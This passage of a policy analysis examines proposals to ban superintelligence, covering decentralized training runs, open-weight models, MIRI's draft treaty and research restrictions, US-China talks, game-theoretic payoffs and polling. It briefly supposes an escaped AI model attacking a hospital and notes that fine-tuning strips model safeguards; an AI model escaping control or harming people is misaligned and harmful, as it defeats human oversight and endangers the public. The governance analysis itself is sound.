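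At that speed the ordinary method is useless. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, and a site would have to send and receive a 32-bit correction for each of them:

(2 × 671 × 10⁹ × 32) / (60 × 10⁶) ≈ 720,000 seconds ≈ 8 days

DeepSeek's training run needed about 235,000 such exchanges, which would take more than 5,000 years.

Newer methods let each site train alone for many steps and then send a compressed summary of what changed. One method from Google DeepMind cuts traffic between sites 500-fold with only a small loss in quality, but the loss grows with the number of sites. Going from one site to eight wastes about a third of the computation, and Epoch AI extrapolates that a run across 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a run in one data centre.

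Large companies have a different reason to spread out their training. Five gigawatts of electricity is hard to find in one place, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a possible 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites. Each site would draw about 800 megawatts, so inspectors could still find it. A ban would be harder to enforce against a run on machines too small to notice.

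The table lists four training runs over the internet, with their compute calculated from the 6ND formula.

| Model and developer | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of MIRI's 10²⁴ cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 6% |
| Consilience (Nous Research) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 29% |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 48% |
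| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis Research) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² | 3% |

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe the training run in *Covenant-72B* as the largest of its kind. It used about a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta had released more than two and a half years earlier. It did slightly worse than Llama 2 70B on some tests of common sense. Lidin and colleagues warn that differences in data and methods make the comparison imprecise.

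Covenant-72B is much closer in size to the proposed legal limits than to frontier training runs. A run twice its size would nearly reach MIRI's cap, and one 21 times its size would reach the limit in the US bill. Epoch AI found that the largest training runs conducted over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. At that rate, a 21-fold increase would take about a year.

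Covenant-72B would still have been fairly easy to police, because each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Eight B200s are about as fast as 18 H100s, just above the 16 that the MIRI draft allows outside declared sites. Pluralis-8B would have been harder to police because most of its 330 contributors used consumer hardware. An undeclared run of this kind would still be illegal, since the machines work together, but the authorities would have to find hundreds of owners. However, the whole network was only about as fast as 40 H100s at its peak. It ran for 40 days and would have needed about four years to reach MIRI's cap.

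Both runs also relied on central services that a government could shut down. Pluralis operated a gatekeeper that each machine had to go through to join, and Covenant's participants exchanged their updates through storage from the internet company Cloudflare. Future developers might manage without such services. Seizing the finished model could be harder, because no participant in the Pluralis run held all of it.

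Epoch AI used older projects to estimate how large these networks could become. At its peak, Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers for medical research, could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, twice the American limit. The equipment that runs Bitcoin is worth about $30 billion, enough to pay for a data centre that could train a frontier model. Epoch AI still thinks training runs over the internet are unlikely to match frontier training runs this decade. Folding@home was also legal and could advertise for volunteers. A forbidden project that advertised would attract police informants, unless it operated from a country that allowed it.

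The internet-governance scholar Milton Mueller doubts that governments can control computing power at all. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports his argument that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure. The runs so far do not support a conclusion that strong, because a thousandfold gap leaves governments much to control. His argument is more convincing against a low cap, which a scattered network could reach much sooner.

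Barnett (2026) suggests in *The Closing Window* that governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but accepts that a competent adversary might disguise the traffic.

### Models that anyone can download

A developer without a data centre can also start from an open-weight model and avoid paying for the original training. The best open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI estimated the average lag at about three months in October 2025, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put it at four to eight months that December. Both estimates rely on imperfect test scores and predate the models of 2026, so the lag may have changed.

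A lag this short limits how long a government can wait before acting. If a closed model released in January turned out to be dangerous, one with similar abilities might become available to download between April and September.

But developers also need large clusters to train strong open-weight models, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta and OpenAI all used them. An effective cap on training would therefore prevent much stronger open-weight models, and people would have to work with the ones already published.

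Nobody could withdraw those models. Barnett notes that the weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Once thousands of people have downloaded the weights, no government can find every copy. Users can also remove many of a model's safeguards with a little further training.

Even an unpublished model is hard to destroy with certainty. Engineers save many copies during training and spread them across different chips, so a company that deleted its model could not prove to a foreign inspector that no copy had survived. Barnett calls this an unsolved problem.

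The proposals differ widely in how they treat existing models. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only the MIRI draft sets a numerical legal limit on further training of existing models. The MIRI and UK drafts would let people keep copies they had already downloaded. Miotti's 2023 treaty would make many of those copies illegal, and according to Reason, so would the US bill. A recall order from the European Commission would not remove copies from private computers.

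A ban on possessing AI models would work best against companies and model-hosting websites. It would make the models harder to find, but police would have to search private computers to enforce it against individuals. The MIRI and UK drafts avoid such searches for mere possession, but retraining a model on a few chips is also hard to detect.

Leaving existing models in use is safe only if they cannot do much to help build more dangerous ones. Barnett assumes that they cannot, though this may change as open-weight models catch up with closed ones such as Claude. If an open-weight model could automate AI research, governments would have to monitor even small clusters that could run it, which he thinks may be prohibitively difficult.

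### The research MIRI would restrict

A small team can discover better algorithms, which would make small networks and old models more useful. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer had eight authors, who trained their largest model in three and a half days on one machine with eight chips.

Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict four kinds of research:

- methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
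- ways to train ASI outside monitored sites or evade the compute caps
- advances in the manufacture of AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

These restrictions would probably cover further work on the methods behind Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities.

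A new Research Controls division, with a representative from each member country, would decide which restricted research could continue under supervision and which had to stop. Members could not fund, teach, publish or host the banned research. The division could change the categories as the field developed.

The treaty's technical body would keep a list of techniques permitted in training runs that need approval. An inspector who found an unlisted technique in a developer's code would have evidence of forbidden research. This check would not apply to experiments below 10²² FLOP, where a new algorithm is likely to first appear, as the transformer did.

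Each country would also need an agency to explain the rules to researchers in related fields and to punish violations. Someone who made a forbidden discovery by accident could report it to the agency through a secure channel.

Scher and colleagues think supervision is feasible because few people do frontier research. They estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. A wider definition would include many more people, since the main chip companies employ about a million and millions more have basic AI skills.

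American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted subjects or now worked on related ones. Each person's own government could supervise the interview. Officials could also track where these people worked and place auditors in organisations that might hide forbidden research, such as former AI laboratories. They might notice that a dozen language-model specialists had taken vaguely described jobs at the same military institute. Barnett also thinks a government would struggle to recruit top researchers for a secret project without anyone noticing.

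Interviews are a poor way to catch a careful liar, so the draft's whistleblower protections also cover people who report forbidden research. Retaliating against them would violate the agreement. The leaders of a secret project would still try to avoid hiring anyone likely to report it.

### Objections to the research ban

Critics of a research ban can argue that scientists should be free to investigate and publish ideas, especially those that may have many harmless uses. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they consider it necessary here because better algorithms could keep improving AI even under a compute cap. They hope to keep the restrictions narrow enough to do negligible damage outside AI.

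Some people who share MIRI's fears worry that a ban would damage safety research. Scientists learn to control AI partly by experimenting on capable models, and they may also need AI assistants to work quickly enough. Scher and colleagues answer that relying on advanced AI to solve the safety problem would be an irresponsible gamble, because early systems might not be controllable. Their draft allows exemptions for safety evaluations. The disagreement depends largely on how much researchers could still learn from existing models.

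The boundary between general and specific research is also vague. The transformer's inventors tested it mainly on translation, so an official in 2017 might have approved it as a specific application. Some work has both safety and commercial value. Researchers developed methods for training AI on human feedback partly to make it follow people's intentions, and companies then used these methods to build popular chatbots.

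Under the MIRI draft, scientists could ask the Research Controls division about doubtful cases. Scher and colleagues compare this role to that of the American agency that decides what counts as a nuclear secret. A scientist could get an answer before starting a project, but a project's importance can be impossible to predict at that stage, as it was with the transformer. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* calls MIRI's proposal a starting point and acknowledges that it may contain mistakes.

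Enforcement is the most serious difficulty. Scher and colleagues concede that a project to find a new kind of AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. They expect most scientists to obey the law, particularly if they can no longer get funding for forbidden research or publish its results. But if 99% of the 5,000 leading technical staff obeyed, the other 50 would still be about six times as many people as wrote the transformer paper. Barnett adds that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate. Interviews would also be much less useful if AI systems could do the research themselves.

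### Past limits on dangerous research

Scher and colleagues cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret as soon as anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. In 1979 the government obtained a temporary order stopping the magazine The Progressive from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. The Supreme Court therefore never decided whether the secrecy rule violates the First Amendment, and a ban on publishing AI research would raise the same question.

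Nuclear secrecy is easier to maintain than secrecy about AI algorithms, because a bomb-maker needs enriched uranium or plutonium as well as knowledge, and few countries can produce either. A better algorithm might be useful to anyone with a few chips.

Encryption is a closer comparison. Until 1996 the United States treated it as a weapon and restricted its export. Strong encryption software still reached the rest of the world because people could copy it over the internet or write their own. Scher and colleagues cite these rules as a precedent, but the outcome shows how hard it is to contain software.

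At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists voluntarily agreed to avoid certain genetic experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. Few laboratories could do this work, and there was little money in it at the time. AI companies, by contrast, would have to give up research that much of their value depends on.

Governments have also broken agreements on biology. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention but secretly expanded a weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned its scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989, 17 years after the treaty. The convention had no inspections, so MIRI's draft might detect violations better, but a team working on algorithms could be far smaller and therefore harder to find.

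A more encouraging precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in 1994 and paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work. An AI ban could put thousands of highly paid specialists out of work. Offering them good jobs might do more to prevent secret research than threatening them with prison.

### Delay and displacement

The gap between internet training and the frontier is the best evidence that stopping the largest companies would buy time. Suppose better algorithms made each operation g times as useful every year, and scattered runs grew s-fold a year. They would close a thousandfold gap with Grok 4 in

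t = ln(1,000) / ln(g × s)

years. If algorithms improved threefold a year and the runs stayed the same size, this would take about 6.3 years. If the runs also kept growing 20-fold a year, it would take only 1.7 years. A ban would probably slow both trends, though by an unknown amount. Matching Grok 4 would also leave developers well short of superintelligence.

Barnett thinks governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that progress in algorithms could slow if training runs stopped getting larger, which would give governments more time.

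Permanent prevention is much less likely. Scher and colleagues point out that people learn from far less data than current AI models need, which suggests that much more efficient algorithms are possible. Once someone publishes such an algorithm, nobody can withdraw it. Barnett rates algorithmic progress and the release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. He advises governments to act early because they may not recognise the point of no return until they have passed it.

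A ban might also move development to people who are harder to supervise. No government has stopped its leading AI companies, so there is no direct evidence of this. Epoch AI expects those companies to avoid training models over the internet because they can build more efficient data centres, but a ban would stop them from building those data centres.

China's ban on Bitcoin mining in 2021 offers some indirect evidence. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of world mining fell from over 40% to zero within months, then recovered to about 20% by January 2022. By then the United States had the largest share. Mining computers can work almost independently, though, so miners can hide and move more easily than developers who need a large, connected cluster.

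Developers who continued in secret would have less money and fewer chips, so they would probably progress more slowly than OpenAI or Google. They would also have no public safety policy and no known office to inspect. A government could end up with AI projects that were less dangerous but that it knew much less about.

Governments can reduce this risk before a ban. Barnett recommends selling fewer AI chips directly to small buyers and encouraging them to rent computing power from large cloud companies instead. The chips would then be easier to find if governments later decided to stop development. But this would also make universities and start-ups more dependent on companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which have their own interest in advanced AI.

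## Whether the United States, China and other states would agree

A ban in one country leaves every other country free to continue. The United States and China matter most because nearly all the leading developers are in one or the other. Each government might prefer both countries stopping to both racing, and still refuse to stop.

### A two-state example

Suppose each of two states can either halt work on superintelligence or race to build it. The payoffs in this example are invented to show which facts matter. If both states halt, each gets 50. If one races alone and avoids a catastrophe, it gets 100 and the other gets 0. If there is a catastrophe, both get 0. If q is the probability that a lone race ends in catastrophe, a state that races alone gets 100 × (1 − q) on average.

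A state that expects its rival to halt does best to halt too if

100 × (1 − q) ≤ 50, so q ≥ 0.5

Below that level of risk, each state would gain by cheating on an agreement. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, which is far too low to deter either state from cheating in this example.

Inspections can make up the difference. Suppose inspectors catch a secret race with probability d, and a state they catch gets 0. Cheating is then worth 100 × (1 − d) × (1 − q). With q = 0.1, halting is the better choice if

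90 × (1 − d) ≤ 50, so d ≥ 0.44

Even a state that saw no danger in superintelligence would keep the agreement once d, its chance of being caught cheating, reached 0.5. The two governments therefore don't need to agree on how dangerous superintelligence is, as long as each thinks the other is likely enough to catch it cheating.

The outcome also depends on what happens if both states race. Suppose each has an even chance of winning, and the haste raises the probability of catastrophe to 0.2. Each state's average payoff is then 100 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 40. The next table gives the first state's payoff, with q = 0.1 and d = 0.5.

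| | The other state halts | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| **Halt** | 50 | 0 |
| **Race** | 45 | 40 |

Both states halting and both states racing are stable outcomes. If both halt, each gets 50, and a state that raced instead would get 45. If both race, each gets 40, and a state that halted alone would get 0. Both would be better off if they halted, but a state that starts in a race has no reason to stop first.

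If a state believes that its rival will halt with probability p and will otherwise race openly, halting is worth 50p and racing is worth 45p + 40(1 − p). Halting is better only if p is at least 0.89. If inspectors could catch 80% of secret races, racing against a state that halts would be worth only 18, and p would need to be only 0.56. Better inspections therefore reduce the temptation to cheat, and a state can choose to halt with less confidence that its rival will do the same.

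The example has two states that choose once, whereas real governments can respond to each other over years and have companies and voters to consider. It also assumes that inspectors catch cheating in time to stop it. Its most questionable assumption is that extinction is no worse than losing the race. If a catastrophe counted as −1,000 instead of 0, each state would halt if the other did once q reached about 4.5%, even without inspections. Much of the disagreement about a treaty depends on how bad and how likely leaders think a catastrophe would be.

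### American and Chinese positions

Trump has rejected international control of AI several times. At the United Nations on 22 September 2026, he said he would not stifle the growth of something "bigger than the industrial revolution", according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He also compared people who warn that AI will kill everyone to people who warn about global warming, according to Borenstein's *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (2026). In November he told a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen, China, that AI was almost entirely good but had some bad elements that needed careful management. He added that his government would not let any "globalist" regulation restrain it, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*.

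His officials have nevertheless been talking to China about narrower risks. The talks began under President Biden, and the first attempt went badly. Chinese officials at a 2024 meeting in Switzerland dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls, according to four attendees cited in the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. But in November 2024 the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

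Trump's administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic revealed Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company withheld it from the public. In May, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said one aim was to keep such models away from "non-state actors", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The two governments can easily agree on this aim, because neither wants terrorists to have powerful hacking tools, and keeping such tools from terrorists doesn't require either country to give up its own.

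At their next summit, in Washington in September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a round of the dialogue in November. Trump told reporters afterwards that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports. Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state news agency.

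The third meeting of the year took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xinhua described Xi's remarks more generally, as being about keeping AI under human control. The two governments have described their agreements differently before. Trump wrote in September that Xi seemed to like the name "super intelligence", while China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

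The dialogue has produced a planned hotline and, according to the United States, a principle for military use. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that officials still had to settle the hotline's details. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. An AI agent breaking into computers in the other country would be a likely reason for a warning.

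A hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for example if an escaped American model attacked a Chinese hospital and Chinese officials thought the attack was deliberate. It would do little to reveal a secret training run, because it depends on each government to report its own incidents. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the current relationship allows, according to VOA. He still thinks talking could help both governments understand the risks.

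Chinese leaders sound more willing to cooperate than Trump does. Xi said in July that no single country should dominate AI, according to Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address*. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that in September foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the AI dialogue with the United States an important pathway and said the UN should have a central role in governing AI. Neither Xi nor Guo accepted a limit on training in these statements. A country that is behind and wants to avoid being shut out would also have reason to say these things, so they are weak evidence that China would stop if the United States did.

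Disputes over chips make the talks harder. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American government announced the new rule on overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI but did not mention chips. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, had suggested in May that separate meetings on chips might improve the atmosphere for talks on AI. Separate meetings may work for setting up a hotline, but negotiations for a treaty based on tracking chips would have to cover both.

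### Other governments

Twenty-two political leaders published a joint statement on 21 September, organised by Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) warns that advanced models pose serious risks to safety and security unless they are properly managed. The leaders want developers to test models before release and let independent evaluators examine them. They also ask UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI passes certain capability thresholds.

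The statement would be a useful basis for a treaty, since a treaty would include both verification and capability thresholds. But it doesn't ask anyone to stop or slow research, as DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* reports, citing Politico. It also has no legal force and leaves the thresholds for later negotiation. Responding for the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) welcomed such calls in *Statement* but said the urgency of the situation required practical solutions.

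The European Union is divided over the statement. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, signed it, as did the leaders of Germany and Spain, but the leaders of France, Italy and Poland did not. Britain was not among the signatories at the launch either. Burnham has since proposed his own Manchester Compact, which contains no ban. Støre told Politico that he would like the G7 and the G20 under Britain's presidency to take up the subject, because those groups are smaller and more focused than the UN.

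Stubb would prefer an organisation like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), within the UN. He wants to keep other options open, apparently with Trump in mind, so that nobody rejects the idea just because the UN is involved. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the statement. He appealed more directly to the two main powers, urging them to begin talks like those between the United States and the Soviet Union at the height of the Cold War, according to Gulf News.

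Many other governments worry as much about access to AI as about its dangers. The statement's signatories include the leaders of Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates. They ask that every region have scientific expertise and the means to evaluate models, so that the gap in countries' ability to benefit from AI does not grow, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). A country like Kenya, which has no frontier developer, would give up little by agreeing not to train very large models. Its government would care more about whether a treaty let Kenyans keep using good models. The United Arab Emirates has more at stake because it plans to build one of the world's largest AI data centres in Abu Dhabi.

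### How long the American lead would last

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China also stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they think the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. They base these estimates on comparisons of published models from 2025. In September 2026, while explaining why he saw no reason to share technology, Trump put the American lead over China at one to two years, but he did not say how he measured it.

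China looks further behind in computing power, since the United States has bought about seven times as much of it since 2022. A country with far fewer chips can still be only months behind, partly because a developer that knows a method works can avoid many failed experiments and can train its own models on the answers of better ones. This advantage disappears when the follower reaches the frontier. Six months is therefore an estimate of how long China would take to match the best American models, and it might need much longer to go on to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody knows how long that last stage would take.

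A lead also determines how long a country can slow down without falling behind. If the leader is L months ahead and continues at a fraction v of its rival's speed, the rival catches up after

L / (1 − v) months

At half speed, a six-month lead would last a year and an 18-month lead three years. Anthropic's six-week training delay uses up almost a quarter of a six-month lead if Chinese developers keep working at full speed and no other American company stays ahead of them.

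Amodei bases his strategy on such a lead. He calls stopping or pausing AI infeasible. He also calls it undesirable, because he believes that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and that developers can make it safe. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not be made safe. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls, which hold China back, giving American companies more time to be careful. He praised the White House for agreeing to the incident hotline.

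Bessent has similarly argued for negotiating from a position of strength, saying that the talks were possible "because we are in the lead" (quoted in Avcioglu 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). The talks did go further in 2026 than in 2024, but the United States was ahead in both years, so the alarm over Mythos explains the progress at least as well.

The two-state example suggests that a large lead makes the trailing state more willing to sign a treaty and the leader less willing. The example assumed that each state had an even chance of winning. If the United States had an 80% chance instead, a race would be worth 100 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 to the United States and 16 to China. With these payoffs, the leader would rather race than sign whenever its chance of winning was above 62.5%. Export controls may therefore make China more willing to negotiate and the United States less willing. They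 also support Chinese officials' suspicion that American talk of safety is a way to hold China back.

Amodei's strategy also gives developers only a limited amount of extra time, and they may not be able to make superintelligence safe before it runs out. A treaty could provide decades, but only if two governments that distrust each other agree to it and keep to it.

### Starting with a ban at home

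Sanders and ControlAI would begin with a national law and use it to seek an international one. Both plans would stop work domestically without first requiring other countries to agree.

Congress can make an international agreement official US policy, as the Sanders bill would, but it cannot make a president negotiate. A formal treaty would also need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. A president could make a less formal agreement without that vote, but the next president could abandon it, as Trump did in 2018 with the agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme. Chinese negotiators would have good reason to ask whether an American promise would last beyond the next election. A law passed by Congress would partly address that concern, since a president couldn't repeal it alone.

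A ban at home would also give negotiators a clearer example to cite, because a country cannot easily persuade another to give up something its own companies are racing to build.

The usual objection is that a country that stops first gives up its bargaining power. The two-state example supports this, because a state that halts alone gets nothing. But the result changes if extinction is much worse than losing. Suppose a catastrophe again counts as −1,000 for everyone, and a race by China alone has a 10% chance of causing one. Halting is then worth −100 to the United States. If r is the probability of catastrophe when both race, joining the race is worth

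50 × (1 − r) − 1,000 × r

which is below −100 once r is more than about 14%. A country would then do better to stop alone if its own participation raised the risk from 10% to 15%. People who expect superintelligence to kill everyone can therefore support a ban at home whatever China does. People who think the main danger is a Chinese victory would not accept these payoffs, because they consider losing much worse than zero.

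### The coalition in the MIRI draft

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would first form an Executive Council and then bring in other states. Scher and colleagues expect most countries to follow once the two leading powers are members.

The council would appoint the head of the technical body, approve its budget and set policy, and each member would have a veto. Only council members would have to pay for the organisation. It could later admit other powerful states or those with particular influence over AI, but Scher and colleagues leave that to negotiation. They acknowledge that other permanent members of the UN Security Council, such as Britain and France, would join only if the agreement served their interests.

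Countries that joined could own and run AI chips under supervision. They would also gain security and access to computing facilities for permitted uses. Countries that stayed out would be denied the chips and the equipment to make them, and might face sanctions. These terms give a government that mainly wants to use AI a strong reason to join, but they would have less effect on a country that already had a large stock of chips or could make its own.

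Taiwan needs a separate arrangement because it makes most of the world's advanced AI chips but China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest modelling this arrangement on how Taiwan is handled under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan is not a party to the treaty, but it says it is bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits inspectors under an agreement with the IAEA and the United States.

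A member could leave after 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. This would deter a small country, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China dismantling its AI industry in order to leave. Scher and colleagues admit that barriers to withdrawal are difficult in practice. They suggest that the two powers could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chips, though they left this out of the draft. Such switches would be a serious security risk if a hacker could operate them.

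### The objection that two countries would rule the rest

Under the draft, the Executive Council could amend the agreement without the consent of the other members. Those members could recommend changes, but the council would not have to adopt them. They could also speak at a review conference every three years, but they would have no vote on amendments. In most treaties, an amendment binds only the countries that accept it. Under this one, Kenya or Germany could join under one set of limits and later be bound by stricter ones that American and Chinese officials had agreed between themselves.

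Scher and colleagues defend the small council on the grounds that it reflects who has power over AI and can change the rules quickly when the technology changes. They say they modelled it on the board of the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency, but that board has 35 member countries. MIRI's proposal is more equal than the NPT in one respect, because its training limits would apply to the United States and China as well, whereas the NPT lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to the rest. Still, 191 states joined the NPT, which suggests that many countries will accept an unequal agreement if it makes them safer and gives them access to useful technology. India, Pakistan and Israel refused to join, and all three built nuclear weapons.

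China's public position is also hard to reconcile with the plan. Its government wants the UN to have the central role, whereas MIRI would give it to two countries. Chinese leaders might accept such a role in private negotiations, but they would have to explain it to countries whose support they have sought by opposing domination of AI.

A larger council would be fairer but slower, especially if every member had a veto. Negotiators could keep a small body for urgent decisions and require a wider vote to make those decisions permanent. The draft already has a similar rule for urgent changes by its technical body.

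### Reaching an agreement in stages

The political will for the full agreement does not exist, so Scher and colleagues describe one way governments could work up to it. They call it a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation. The next table compares its early stages with what the two governments have done.

| Stage | What MIRI's scenario includes | Progress by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
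| 1. Trust | A joint declaration by both leaders; a promise not to be first to use AI to attack critical infrastructure; work on chip tracking | Agreements on nuclear weapons and, by the American account, military decisions; no promise on cyberattacks in the published results |
| 2. Openness | Secure channels; yearly confidential reports on important AI systems and data centres; notice of large training runs | Agreement to create an incident channel and plans to exchange testing practices |
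| 3. Limits | Negotiations on training caps, chip monitoring and research; trials of verification | Trump rejects international controls |
| 4. Agreement | The full treaty takes effect | None |

The two governments have started parts of the first two stages, but they have not agreed to any restrictions on how they develop AI. Moving to the third stage is a much bigger step than moving to the second, because a government can exchange testing methods while still competing to develop AI, but a cap on training would require its companies to give up their most valuable projects.

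Small agreements can still help by giving officials practice at working together and showing whether the other side keeps its word. An agreement to give notice of large training runs would be especially useful, because each government could compare what it was told with its own intelligence. However, leaders may treat a small step such as a hotline as sufficient and lose interest in anything more difficult.

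Agreement could also come too late. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated intermittently for nine years before signing the 1991 treaty that reduced their nuclear arsenals. Scher and colleagues warn that verification gets harder as chips spread and algorithms improve, so their proposed treaty, if negotiated slowly, could be unenforceable by the time states agreed to it. Governments have moved faster when the danger was obvious. After the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, American and Soviet negotiators agreed on a hotline within eight months and a partial ban on nuclear tests within ten.

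### What voters think

Democratic governments are more likely to accept an agreement that requires sacrifices if voters want one. Polls in the United States and Britain show wide support for caution, but the results depend on the questions asked.

The Future of Life Institute asked the survey question closest to the proposed bans when it polled 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. It found that 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The 64% includes people who would accept superhuman AI after enough safety work, so it does not show majority support for the permanent ban in the Sanders bill.

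In January 2025, YouGov asked a more direct question in a poll of more than 2,000 adults in Britain for ControlAI, and 60% favored outlawing the development of AI "smarter than humans". That phrase is simpler than the legal definition in Sobel's bill and could cover systems the bill would allow.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which the Future of Life Institute lists among its projects, presents a more recent poll of American voters, from 19 and 20 February 2026. Respondents chose between pairs of opposing statements. Voters across the political spectrum chose human control and legal accountability for companies over rapid development with little regulation. Paired statements can make a choice look simpler than it is, and few people would choose the statement that sounds less human. The results are better evidence of support for stricter rules than of support for a ban.

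All three polls come from groups that campaign for restrictions. Gallup does not, and in spring 2025 it asked 3,128 American adults to weigh safety rules against the speed of AI development. It ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead in technology. 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible. This shows strong support for accepting slower development, but stopping development would be a much larger sacrifice.

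Chinese opinion appears to be more favorable to AI. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos cautions that its Chinese sample is more urban and educated than the general population. The question was also about everyday products, and people can like a translation app and still fear superintelligence. Chinese leaders do not face competitive national elections, so public opinion would influence them less directly.

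The American and British poll questions described here did not ask people to choose between halting alone and continuing to compete with China. Someone who wants superintelligence delayed until it is safe might support a treaty with inspections but oppose a ban that applied only to their own country. Pollsters could test this by asking the same people about both policies.

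## Acting against countries that refuse or cheat

A government could refuse to join a ban on superintelligence, leave it later, or stay in and break it. The other members would have different legal rights in each case and would have to decide whether using those rights was worth the danger.

### What international law allows

Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates duties only for states that consent to it. A country that never signed a ban would therefore not violate the ban by training a prohibited model. Members of the ban could still refuse to sell that country chips, deny visas to its officials or withhold aid, because governments are mostly free to choose which countries they deal with.

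The UN Security Council has much more power over such a country. It can declare that a situation threatens peace and then impose sanctions or authorise force, and its decisions bind every UN member. In 2004 it ordered all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists, regardless of which treaties they had signed. But Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States each have a veto, so the Council could act against a small country without powerful allies, but not against any of those five.

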